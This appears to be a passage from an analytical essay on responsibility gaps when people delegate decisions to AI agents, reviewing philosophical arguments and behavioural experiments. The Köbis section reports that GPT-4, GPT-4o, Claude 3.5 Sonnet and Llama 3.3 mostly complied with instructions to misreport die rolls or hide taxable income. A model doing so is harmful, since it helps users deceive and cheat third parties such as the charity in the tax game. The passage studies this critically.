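If the machine cannot be responsible itself, nobody is. Matthias expected society to keep using such machines and concluded that it would have to face this gap in responsibility. Most language-model agents don't change their parameters during use, but the argument also applies to them, because no developer can list in advance how a model will respond to every instruction and web page.

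A common reply is that the people who deploy the machine are responsible. The woman could not have predicted a bid of 800, but she could have foreseen that an agent with no spending limit might overbid. Someone who knows that a machine is unpredictable can set a limit, test it first or leave it switched off. On this view, the first step sets the standard of prediction too high.

The reply works best when someone skipped a sensible precaution. If the woman set a limit and the developer tested the agent thoroughly, but harm still followed, nobody may be at fault. Defenders of Matthias can say that this is the gap he described. Others, such as the philosopher Peter Königs, doubt that such cases are a serious problem. People already live with accidents that are nobody's fault, and a legal system can decide who pays without finding anyone to blame.

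Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that designers can build meaningful human control into a system if it meets two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it ("tracking"). At least one person involved in its design or use must also understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it ("tracing"). A bidding agent could meet both conditions without its principal approving each bid, provided that it stopped when, for example, a listing turned out to be for stolen goods.

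Their account disputes Matthias's third step, since a person can have the required control without predicting each action. The gap remains for systems that fail the account's conditions. The account is also harder to apply to a coordinating system with many principals. In an auction, for example, the final price may not track any principal's reasons, even if each agent tracks those of its own principal.

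Christian List's reply concerns groups. Suppose a committee will launch an automated purchasing scheme only if the software is reliable and any losses would be small. The members vote on each question separately:

| | Is the software reliable? | Would losses be small? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | — |

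Suppose a three-member committee will launch a scheme if a majority votes yes on each of two questions. A votes yes on both, B only on the first and C only on the second. Both questions pass, so the committee launches a scheme that two of its members oppose. If the scheme fails, blaming A alone would be odd, and B and C can each point to a vote against it. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group can itself be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. In 2021 List compared such groups with AI systems. He suggested that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made them capable of acting as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to another party.

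The committee is a good candidate for group responsibility because it has a procedure for deciding as one body. A company that runs a team of agents may be another. The bidders in an auction have no shared goal and never decide anything together, so List's reply leaves open who should answer for an auction's result.

### The moral crumple zone

People can also hold the wrong person responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

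One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. The pilots made errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in a confusing emergency. Explaining the crash only by pilot error leaves out the role of the designers and the airline.

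An approval button can create the same arrangement in an ordinary office. An employee who must approve 300 purchases an hour has 12 seconds for each, so she cannot check many of them, yet her name is on every one. Every outcome leads back to a person, but that is not enough to satisfy the tracing condition, which also requires her to understand the system she answers for.

Tomašev and colleagues warn against placing people in delegation chains merely to absorb liability. They recommend that software let routine decisions through and require a written justification or manual action when the stakes or the uncertainty are higher. If the software asks too often, people stop reading the requests. Experiments on delegated decisions can test whether observers shift blame toward a nearby person.

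### The Accountability Horizon

The preprint *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) claims to prove that a responsibility gap becomes unavoidable when machines are autonomous enough. Its model gives people and software the same basic parts: internal states, observations, available actions and a policy that turns states into actions. An agent is human if biological cognition determines its policy, and artificial if algorithms both carry out its policy and update its internal states.

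The proof uses two measures of an artificial agent's autonomy, each between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts outside the range its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's. Multiplying the two gives compound autonomy. In a hospital example, a diagnostic model has an executive autonomy of 0.30 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.85, so its compound autonomy is about 0.26.

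The theorem concerns loops of influence that contain at least one person and one machine. In the hospital, the diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a physician, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model. Tibebu and Shemtaga want to divide responsibility for such a loop's outcomes into individual shares that satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability.** A participant has a share only if her action changed the probability of the outcome.
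- **Foreseeability.** Her share is no larger than the probability that she could have given the outcome when she acted.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one participant's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy among the artificial agents in such loops, and n the number of participants in the smallest loop. The theorem states that no division of responsibility satisfies all four axioms when

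Λ > 1 − 1/n.

In the proof, everyone in the loop has to predict machines that are partly unpredictable. The preprint argues that nobody can therefore give the loop's outcome a probability above 1 − Λ. By Foreseeability, nobody's share can exceed 1 − Λ. Participants outside the loop have no effect on the outcome, so their shares are zero by Attributability. The shares therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ), and Completeness fails if that is below 1. The proof does not use Non-vacuity.

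In the preprint's model of a trading firm, the smallest loop has three participants and Λ is 0.621. Each participant can bear at most 1 − Λ, or 0.379, of the responsibility, so their shares can total up to about 1.14, which is enough to cover all of it. If Λ rises to 0.70, the shares can total at most 0.90, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to no one. The theorem does not apply to systems without such loops, whatever their level of autonomy. One example is a system in which officials review AI drafts and send nothing back.

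Foreseeability is the axiom to drop. Suppose a woman leaves a candle burning, knowing there is a 1% chance of a fire, and the house burns down. Under the axiom she can bear at most 1% of the responsibility, and nobody bears the other 99%, even though no machine or loop is involved. In law and ethics, she can usually be held responsible only if she could have foreseen a fire, but once she meets that condition she can bear all of the responsibility. The axiom instead makes foreseeability a limit on how much responsibility she can bear, which confuses a share of responsibility with a probability.

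The candle example also contradicts the preprint's companion claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. The proof of that claim assumes that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1, but in this example they add up to 0.01.

The prediction step also has a problem. Suppose Λ is 0.7 and a trading loop either raises a price or does not. According to the preprint, no participant can give either result a probability above 0.3. But the two probabilities must add up to 1, so one of them is at least 0.5. The axioms might still contradict each other for an unlikely outcome, but that would be because the outcome is unlikely, as in the candle example, whether or not the machines are autonomous.

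If three people deciding by majority are all certain to vote yes, changing any one vote leaves the result the same, so under attributability none of them has an effect and nobody is responsible for the unanimous decision. Legal theorists avoid this by asking whether each vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough to decide the matter. Any two yes votes are enough here, and each voter belongs to such a pair, so all three meet the test. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this test, but their formula measures the change in probability instead.

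The preprint also considers weaker axioms. If the shares need to add up to only 0.9, the threshold for a three-member loop rises from 0.67 to 0.70. If a causal link between the outcome and the group as a whole is enough, the impossibility disappears, according to the preprint, and the model comes close to List's position. A test on 3,000 randomly generated systems found no exceptions, but it used the theorem's own formula to compute the shortfall, so it could reveal only coding errors. The preprint describes the test as a check of internal consistency. It does not establish a level of autonomy beyond which accountability fails.

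### What must pass down a chain of delegates

Even without loops, it can become unclear who is responsible when an agent delegates to other agents. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, asks what a delegation must preserve and lists authority, budget, constraints, provenance, accountability, deadlines and the right to revoke. Foster considers this an open problem that computer scientists must solve before agents can be combined as reliably as ordinary programs.

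Suppose the woman gives her agent 500 to furnish a kitchen and tells it to buy nothing damaged. The agent hires one program to search listings and two to bid.

| What passes down | How it should pass | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Each delegate gets only what its task needs | The search program can also make purchases |
| Budget | The agent divides it, and the parts total no more than 500 | Each bidder receives 500, and together they spend 1,000 |
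| Limits | Every delegate receives them in full | A bidder buys a cracked chair |
| Revocation | Cancelling one mandate cancels all those beneath it | She stops her agent, but the bidders continue |
| Provenance | A record links each task to whoever assigned it | Nobody can tell which instruction led to a purchase |

The budget row differs from the others because spending uses money up, so two programs can't both spend the same 500 the way they can share permission to read a website. For authority, Tomašev and colleagues propose that a delegate pass on only the permissions a subtask requires, and that the software cancel permissions along the whole chain when it detects suspicious behaviour.

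*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes the principal, who can withdraw an agent's authority to act for her, from the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down. They may be different parties, as when a customer gives a mandate to an agent that a vendor operates. While the mandate is in force, the agent is answerable to the principal for its conduct. When no mandate is in force, Ferreira assigns responsibility to the owner. If a bidding agent kept buying after the customer had cancelled its mandate, the vendor would therefore be responsible.

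Information has to travel back up the chain. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues propose, agent B checks the work of its sub-agent C, signs a report and sends it to agent A. A relies on B's ability to check C's work instead of inspecting it. Small errors accumulate in such a chain. If each of five checks is correct 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are correct only about 77% of the time. If the checkers are copies of one model, they may all miss the same mistake.

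Claims for losses follow the contracts. If C's mistake costs A 100, A recovers the money from B, and B seeks it from C. B remains liable for its subcontractor's mistake, so B bears the loss if C cannot pay. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Agents that cannot afford the liability will stop and ask. If they do so often, the principal will approve steps she cannot judge, and the firebreak becomes a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for failures she had little control over.

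A complete record also may not reveal the mistake. Foster points out that a failure can result from a series of decisions that were each reasonable at the time. He adds that automated methods for finding the responsible agent and the decisive error remain unreliable, even with the most advanced models.

### Outcomes that come from interaction

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were each asking more than $1 million for a textbook on flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the higher price peaked at about $23.7 million. Each seller could have given a sensible reason for its own rule. One wanted to be slightly cheaper, and the other may have hoped to sell a copy that it would first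 have to buy.

In "Coordination transparency" (*AI & Society*), Bohr argues that prevailing frameworks make a category error when they apply human-centred tools to coordination distributed across agents. Explaining each output after the fact misses the interactions that produce the behaviour. His alternative combines logs of the interactions between agents, live monitoring of how they coordinate, hooks that let someone intervene, and boundary conditions.

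The textbook's price spiral shows why the joint view matters. A log of both sellers' prices would have revealed the spiral within a few rounds, and a monitor could have suspended both listings. Examining either seller's software alone would have shown only that it multiplied a price. The same holds for the two self-driving cars that jam the motorway.

"Category error" is still too strong, because a control on one decision-maker can prevent a joint failure. A price ceiling in either seller's program would have ended the spiral. Investigators also need to know each seller's reasons to distinguish a careless rule from a deliberate attempt to push up prices. Bank runs and traffic jams among people have the same structure, so the problem is not peculiar to software, and financial regulators already watch whole markets as well as individual traders.

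In a market, joint logs would also have to go to someone who does not compete with the sellers, because rivals who could see each other's pricing rules might find it easier to collude. Builders of these systems have not settled what they should disclose. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026), a study of early adopters who build systems of several language-model agents, describes transparency in such systems as still under-defined.

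Logs and monitors supply information, but Fox concluded from his review of human institutions that transparency does not necessarily produce accountability. Someone must also have a duty to explain the joint outcome and face consequences if the explanation is poor. In the textbook case, Amazon was better placed than either seller to answer for the outcome because it could see both prices and suspend the listings. The operator of a coordinating system will often be in that position, and can answer for the system's rules and for failing to intervene, even when no participant chose the result.

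## Experiments on people who hand a decision to a machine

People may ask a machine to do something that they would not do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes ride-sharing software, designed to maximise profit, that urged drivers to relocate so that an artificial shortage would raise fares. Its owners may never have asked for a shortage. Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments on how people make such requests of machines, with more than 8,000 participants according to a summary of the same name from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

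### Cheating on a die roll

In the main task, each participant saw a die roll on her screen, reported a number and earned that many US cents. She did this ten times. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

In the first experiment, 152 of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and the researchers varied how they instructed it:

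| Who reported | What the participant decided | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each report, one at a time | 95% |
| A program following explicit rules | Which number to report for each of the six faces | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Which of three sets of past reports to train it on: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Where to set a seven-step dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

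A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those who could delegate did so, whichever kind of program they had, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's discomfort with seeing themselves as dishonest. To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to write that a 1 should become a 6, whereas with the dial she can select profit as the goal and leave the false reports to the program.

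This does not explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% under explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, since those participants spelled out the lie in full. The drop may have occurred because they had to write the rule only once, whereas people who report for themselves have to lie repeatedly.

Confusion about the dial could have produced an honesty rate close to 15%. Only one of its seven settings, the "maximize accuracy" end, counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the institute's summary reports that between a third and a half of the dishonest dial users chose the maximum-profit setting, which is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial and twice what random choice would give. The main results also held when the researchers changed the dial's labels, and when they compared the totals reported instead of sorting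 people into honest and dishonest. The dial did lead to more cheating, though part of the gap between 50% and 15% may arise because six of its seven settings were dishonest, compared with two of the three training sets.

The die-roll task is not a coordinating system, because no other participant gained or lost from these reports. It shows how the form of a mandate affects what people ask for. Telling a bidding agent to "get a good deal" is closer to setting the dial than to writing rules.

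### Whether the delegate goes along

In later experiments, principals wrote their instructions in ordinary language. Each of 390 people reported some rolls herself, wrote an instruction for a human agent and wrote another for a chatbot. The first two experiments, which used programs, had no human delegate for comparison. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, judging by the reports the principals said they had expected, which is close to the rate under explicit rules. Instructions for people and for the chatbot did not differ significantly, so using a machine did not by itself make the requests more dishonest.

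The difference appeared when the agents carried out the instructions. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people as agents, offered them 5 cents for each report that matched what the principal wanted, and gave the same instructions to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When the principal wanted a six every time, people complied in 42% of cases and GPT-4 in 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The gap remained when people received the instructions written for the chatbot and GPT-4 received those written for people.

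If 100 principals ask for full cheating, human agents will submit about 42 fully dishonest sets of reports and GPT-4 will submit about 93. Switching from human agents to GPT-4 would more than double that number, even if no principal became less honest.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. Each dollar they hid saved them 35 cents that would have gone to the charity. This time, principals asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from people. They intended to declare 82.9% of their income through a machine and 85.0% through a person, a statistically significant difference.

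When principals in the tax game asked their agents to declare no income, human agents complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61%. Each refused outright and declared the full income in 35% of cases. Human agents more often hid only part of the income, doing so in 39% of cases, compared with 4% for GPT-4.

Köbis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In the die-roll task, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests for full cheating, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. (The 93% for GPT-4 comes from a slightly different set of instructions.) Compliance was lower in the tax game, but each model still complied in most cases. These four models date from 2023 and 2024, and new tests are needed to establish whether the finding holds for later ones.

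### Warnings that reduce compliance

The researchers then added one of three warnings to the instructions. The mildest was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. A more specific one described inaccurate reporting of the die roll as dishonest. The strongest was a ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each warning either in the system prompt, where an operator puts instructions that the user doesn't see, or at the end of the principal's message.

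In the die-roll task, every version of the warning made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the ban came at the end of the principal's message. In the tax game, milder warnings placed there also worked, except on Llama 3.3. It is unclear why GPT-4 responded so readily. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the newer models more strongly to please users.

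The most effective warning, a task-specific ban, is also the hardest to use. A principal who wants to cheat will not add a ban to her own message, and a model's developer cannot write one for every task in advance. The operator of a coordinating system is better able to write one because it knows which false inputs would do damage. For example, an auction house could add a ban on fake rival bids to every instruction, but only for agents that run on its own platform.

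Principals can also get around a warning by choosing a different agent. In a supplementary experiment, participants saw the past reports of several agents and picked one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Blame for a bad outcome

A principal may delegate to avoid other people's disapproval as well as her own. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether this works, with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then decided whether her own answers or a delegate's would determine a stranger's pay. The delegate was another participant in one treatment and an algorithm in the other. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room, so neither kind of delegate was better at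 the puzzles. The computer drew one answer at random, and the stranger received extra money only if it was correct.

Of the 76 participants who could delegate to a person, 35 did so (46%). Of the 73 who could delegate to the algorithm, 41 did so (56%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). In both groups, participants who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate.

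The stranger could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. She chose an amount for each possible case before learning which one had occurred. The average adjustments, in euro cents, were:

| Delegate available and outcome | Decision-maker used own work | Decision-maker delegated | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, bad outcome | +85.3 | +129.6 | 44.3 | 0.041 |
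| Person, bad outcome | +72.9 | +82.6 | 9.7 | 0.559 |
| Machine, good outcome | +237.8 | +270.0 | 32.2 | 0.106 |
| Person, good outcome | +202.8 | +209.4 | 6.6 | 0.720 |

Strangers on average paid a bonus even after a bad outcome, so "less punishment" here means a larger bonus. Compared with decision-makers who had failed through their own work, those whose machine had failed received 44 cents more. Those who had relied on another person received only about 10 cents more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

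Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment more easily than human delegates do. That claim depends on comparing 44 cents with 10 cents, but they tested each treatment separately. Their p-values imply that the gap of about 35 cents has a standard error of roughly 27 cents, which gives a p-value of about 0.2. The experiment therefore does not establish that a machine protects people from punishment better than a human delegate does. Strangers also paid people 32 cents more for using the machine when the outcome was good, so they may have approved of using it in general rather than specifically excusing its failures, though this difference is not significant either.

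The strangers could not reward or punish the delegate, so the results do not show who or what received any remaining blame. They also do not settle whether there is a responsibility gap, because people may punish someone less than she deserves. Unlike the pilots in Elish's moral crumple zone, these participants had chosen to use the algorithm, and they received no extra blame when it failed.

### Committing to a plan before the game

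Delegation can also make people more cooperative. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied a game that models problems such as climate change, where a group must pay to avoid a shared loss. Each of six players starts with 40 units of money and puts 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, the players keep the money they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it.

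If all six players give 2 each round, the fund reaches exactly 120 and each keeps 20. If one player gives nothing while the others continue to give 2, the fund stops at 100. She still has 40, but only a 10% chance of keeping it, so on average she ends up with 4. She gains by giving nothing only if the others make up the shortfall.

When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. In another 15 groups, each participant chose one of five programs to play for her, and 13 of these groups succeeded. Three of the programs gave a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4), one gave only when the others had not given too much, and one gave only when the others had given enough. In 8 further groups, participants set the rules of their own programs, and 7 of these groups succeeded.

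Altogether, 20 of the 23 groups that used programs (87%) reached the target, compared with 67% of those without. But the numbers are small, with a p-value of about 0.2 on Fisher's exact test, and the groups without programs came from an earlier experiment. The participants' choices add some support for a real difference. Compared with the predictions of a model based on people's direct play, more participants chose the program that always gave 4, and fewer chose the one that never gave. Payoffs were also more unequal when programs played.

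Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the programs worked as commitment devices by holding people to their plans. Without a program, a person who plans to give 2 each round may stop when she sees the others give little in the third round, out of anger or fear that they will exploit her.

Committing to a strategy in advance is different from handing over a choice. A participant who picks the program that gives only when others have given enough has decided what to do in each situation, and gives up only the chance to change her mind. A participant who sets the die-roll dial to the middle has not decided what to report when the die shows a 3, and leaves the program to determine that. Similarly, a bidder who uses a script that always bids 80 has committed to a strategy, while one who instructs a program to "get a good deal" has handed over the choice of what to bid.

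In an earlier experiment that Fernández Domingos and colleagues review, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch found that people behaved more fairly through programs than when they dealt with others directly. The same happened when people stated, before the game, what they would do in every possible situation. The improvement may therefore come from deciding in advance, which people can do without a machine. Results from groups of three people and three programs fit this explanation. The people in them had made no commitment, and 11 of the 16 groups reached the target, about the same rate as groups made up only of people.

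### Why delegation can increase both cheating and cooperation

The die-roll and collective-risk results can both hold because the incentives differ. In the die-roll task, participants always earn more by reporting a higher number than they rolled, and nobody else can react, so a program that maximises profit will always lie. In the collective-risk game, even a selfish player loses if the fund falls short. She has difficulty keeping to a plan that would benefit her, and a commitment helps her do so.

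The instructions also differed. The collective-risk programs followed explicit rules, whereas people in the die-roll task cheated most when they gave the machine a vague goal. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because explicit rules also reduced honesty in the die-roll task.

Research on human delegates has found a similar split. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found that people who had to share money chose agents who would give away the least. Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani found that delegation raised contributions to public goods that require a minimum total. Fernández Domingos and colleagues review both results and suggest that delegation may suit coordination problems particularly well.

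*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. One way to find out would be to offer some players in the collective-risk game the goal dial and others explicit rules. Since the payoffs would be the same, any difference between the groups would come from how players instructed the machine.

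### When people keep the final say

Most participants in the collective-risk experiment said they would rather play for themselves next time, even though groups with programs had succeeded more often. In the die-roll and tax experiments with written instructions, 74% of principals said they would rather do future tasks themselves. Some of them might still accept help that left the decision to them.

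Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared three kinds of help in a bargaining game with 243 participants in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips whose values differed from player to player and were private. If a red chip is worth 1 to one player and 3 to another, moving it to the second player creates a surplus of 2, which the two can divide through what she gives in return. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help:

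- An advisor suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, provided all three forms of help. Players could go without help on any turn, and the other players could not see whether they had used it.

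When asked which they would want in future, 44% of participants chose the advisor, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none of them. But groups with access to the advisor had the smallest gain in bargaining. Groups without AI in an earlier experiment had achieved 53.7% of the largest possible surplus. Groups with access to an advisor achieved 0.6 percentage points more than that, those with a coach 2.6 more and those with a delegate 8.4 more. Only the gain with a delegate was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons (p = 0.10).

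Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Trades that began with the model's help created more surplus than trades people proposed on their own, but people often changed or ignored the help. Players altered 29% of the offers they requested from the advisor, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Only 31% of players changed their offer after the coach commented on it. The delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged.

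The trades that players accepted only partly support this account:

| Kind of help available | Trades proposed with AI | Average surplus | Trades proposed without AI | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 158 | 3.20 | 157 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 157 | 2.90 | 200 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 160 | 3.29 | 186 | 3.11 |

Trades that began with the advisor were almost as numerous and as valuable as those that began with the delegate. The total surplus (the number of trades times their average surplus) was about 926 in the advisor games and 1,105 in the delegate games. About 158 of the 179 difference comes from trades that people proposed without AI. Changes to the advisor's suggestions can therefore explain only a small part of the gap directly.

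Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's good offers led people to make better offers of their own. But a similar number of good trades began with the advisor, and people's own offers did not improve in those games. Players may also have handed the delegate the turns they found hard and kept the easy ones, which would make their own offers look better even if they bargained no better.

The account also implies that more delegation should produce more surplus, but the results give no sign that removing people altogether would help. Simulated groups made up entirely of AI agents reached 59.5% of the maximum surplus, slightly less than the 62.1% estimated for groups whose players could use a delegate and did so for only about half of their offers. The difference is within the margin of error.

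Time pressure is another possible cause. The model took more than 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond. Players with an advisor or a coach then had to read its answer and decide in the time left, while the delegate acted at once.

The filter may also help to build trust, which the game does not measure. People tended to favour small, even swaps, and Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a way of building trust. Trust is of little use to strangers who trade for nine turns, but colleagues who negotiate every month may be right to give up some surplus for it.

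### Small stakes and online samples

Little money depended on any of these decisions. Cheating on the die rolls earned at most 25 cents, and a human agent who refused to cheat gave up at most 50. The bargainers received an average bonus of about $4.50 on top of $10 for taking part. Larger sums would increase both the temptation to cheat and the reason to fear detection. Nobody fined the die-roll cheats, whereas a trader who tells software to misreport leaves a written instruction that an investigator could find. Earlier studies have linked cheating on die rolls to fare-dodging and deceptive selling, so the task offers some evidence about honesty outside the laboratory. But the people in those studies acted for themselves, and the 15% honesty rate with the dial is not an estimate for any real market.

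Low stakes may also make people careless about their mandates. For 25 cents, few participants would spend long working out what the middle of the dial does. Someone instructing an agent to buy a house has more reason to check, and might write explicit limits even if the software asks only for a goal.

Köbis and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and for most experiments they sought samples that matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. Zhu and colleagues also used Prolific, while the blame and collective-risk experiments took place at universities. People who sign up for online studies may be more used than the general public to giving instructions to software, or more willing to rush through a task.

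The tax experiment shows another difficulty with online recruits. Of 993 principals, the researchers excluded 41 as probable bots and 257 because their instructions made no sense for the task, such as a request to change the tax rate. They had to do this to measure dishonesty, since they could infer little about a writer's intentions from a confused instruction. In a real market, though, confused principals also take part, and their agents act on whatever they write.

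Each experiment also lasted only one session. The dial makes cheating easier because a participant can tell herself that she doesn't know exactly what the program will do. After using the same agent for a few months, she would know what "maximize profit" produces. She might then feel as responsible as if she had written the rule herself, or she might stop thinking about it.

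## Experiments on people who know the other party is a machine

When someone uses software to bargain for them, the result depends partly on how other people treat the software. People who know they are dealing with a program may offer it less than they would have offered the person it represents. Comparing deals struck by people with deals struck by software cannot show whether this happens, because the software may also bargain differently. Researchers have to keep the bargaining behaviour the same and change only whether participants believe it comes from a person or a program.

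Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, analysed the choices of 2,234 people in the United States who bargained online in groups of three. Each participant saw a label, "Human" or "AI", on each of her two opponents, but a person controlled every position. Participants did not know their own labels, so a label could affect a player only through how the others treated her.

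### Bargaining under a label

In each of ten rounds, a group of three players divided 12 points. A division became final once two or all three players had agreed on it for ten seconds, and a player outside the agreement got nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Each group kept the same members and labels throughout, and one randomly drawn round determined each player's bonus.

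In groups with both labels, players labelled "Human" earned 87.9 pence per round on average and players labelled "AI" earned 72.5 pence, about 18% less. The gap has two parts. Players labelled "AI" took part in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for those labelled "Human", and when they did take part they received 87.3 pence instead of 99.6. Multiplying each difference by the average of the other quantity gives the size of each part:

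- exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × 93.5 pence ≈ 4.4 pence
- worse terms: (99.6 − 87.3) × 0.859 ≈ 10.6 pence

Worse terms therefore account for about 70% of the gap. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of bargaining, Baranski and co-authors found that women earned less than men mostly because other players left them out of agreements. An organiser who checked only whether people with AI representatives were included in deals would miss most of the disadvantage that Godazgar and colleagues measured. Even when all three players agreed, that disadvantage was about 11.7 pence.

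Players made lower offers to opponents labelled "AI" from the first proposal of the round. Those who faced one opponent with each label offered about 3.3 points to the "Human" and about 2.5 to the "AI".

A lone "AI" player was left out of two-player deals more often than chance would predict, but a lone "Human" player was not. If labels had no effect, each of the three possible pairs would make a third of these deals. In groups with one "AI" player, the published counts imply that the two "Human" players made about 46% of the deals with each other. In groups with two "AI" players, those two made about 31% of the deals together, close to a third.

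The researchers assigned the labels in rotation and people made all the decisions, so the label caused the gap, and differences in bargaining skill between people and machines did not contribute to it. Some of the effect may have been indirect, because a player who receives poor offers for several rounds may start to accept them. Her later earnings would then reflect her own concessions as well as other people's initial reactions to her label.

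The researchers also varied what "AI" meant. Half of the groups read that it might be an autonomous agent trained on human play, and the other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent. The gap was 16.0 pence in the first case and 14.8 in the second. Godazgar and colleagues had expected a weaker reaction when the agent was acting for a person. They found little sign of this, although their test could not quite rule out an effect of the size they had chosen in advance as worth detecting. People who delegate to an agent may therefore be worse off because of other people's attitudes to machines.

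### Earlier experiments with computer players

Economists have used computer players in experiments for more than fifty years. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 such studies and concluded that people generally act more selfishly and more rationally against computers, and often learn to exploit them. For example, in public-goods games, where each person can keep her money or put it into a fund that benefits everyone, people typically contributed about half as much when the other members were programs.

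People who give less to a program are not necessarily prejudiced against it. The programs in most of these studies received no money, so generosity towards them helped nobody except perhaps the experimenter. March cites an experiment by Yamakawa and Okano in which contributions rose when other participants received the programs' earnings. This is hard to reconcile with the bargaining result, where a human principal made little difference. The results may differ because participants are more aware of a person behind the program when the instructions state who gets its money than when they mention only that someone may have delegated a decision.

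Most of the studies in the review also told participants in detail how the program would play, and about half used programs that followed an equilibrium strategy. A participant who knows exactly what her opponent will do can calculate her best reply, which makes her look more rational whatever she thinks of machines. Only 54 of the 90 studies compared play against programs with play against people. In the cleanest comparisons, the programs copied the choices of earlier human participants, and people generally still played differently against them than against other people.

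The review covers strategic games, but people also treat machines differently when given a chance to lie to them. Cohn and co-authors, whose work Fernández Domingos and colleagues summarise, found that people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. Here people lied to the machine, whereas in the die-roll experiments the machine lied for its principal. Cohn and co-authors also found that dishonest people preferred to deal with machines. If an office lets customers choose between a clerk and a labelled agent, the agent may therefore receive more false claims, partly because dishonest customers are more likely to choose it.

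In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) separated distrust of machines from willingness to exploit them. In their trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give each of them 70 points, or take 100 for herself and leave the other with nothing. She chooses knowing that the first player has trusted her, so she has no reason to worry about what the first player will do.

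The researchers compared 600 new participants in Japan with 604 from their earlier study in the United States. Each participant played once, either against a person or against an AI agent that cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

| Choice in the trust game | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player trusts | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
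| Second player returns the trust | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |

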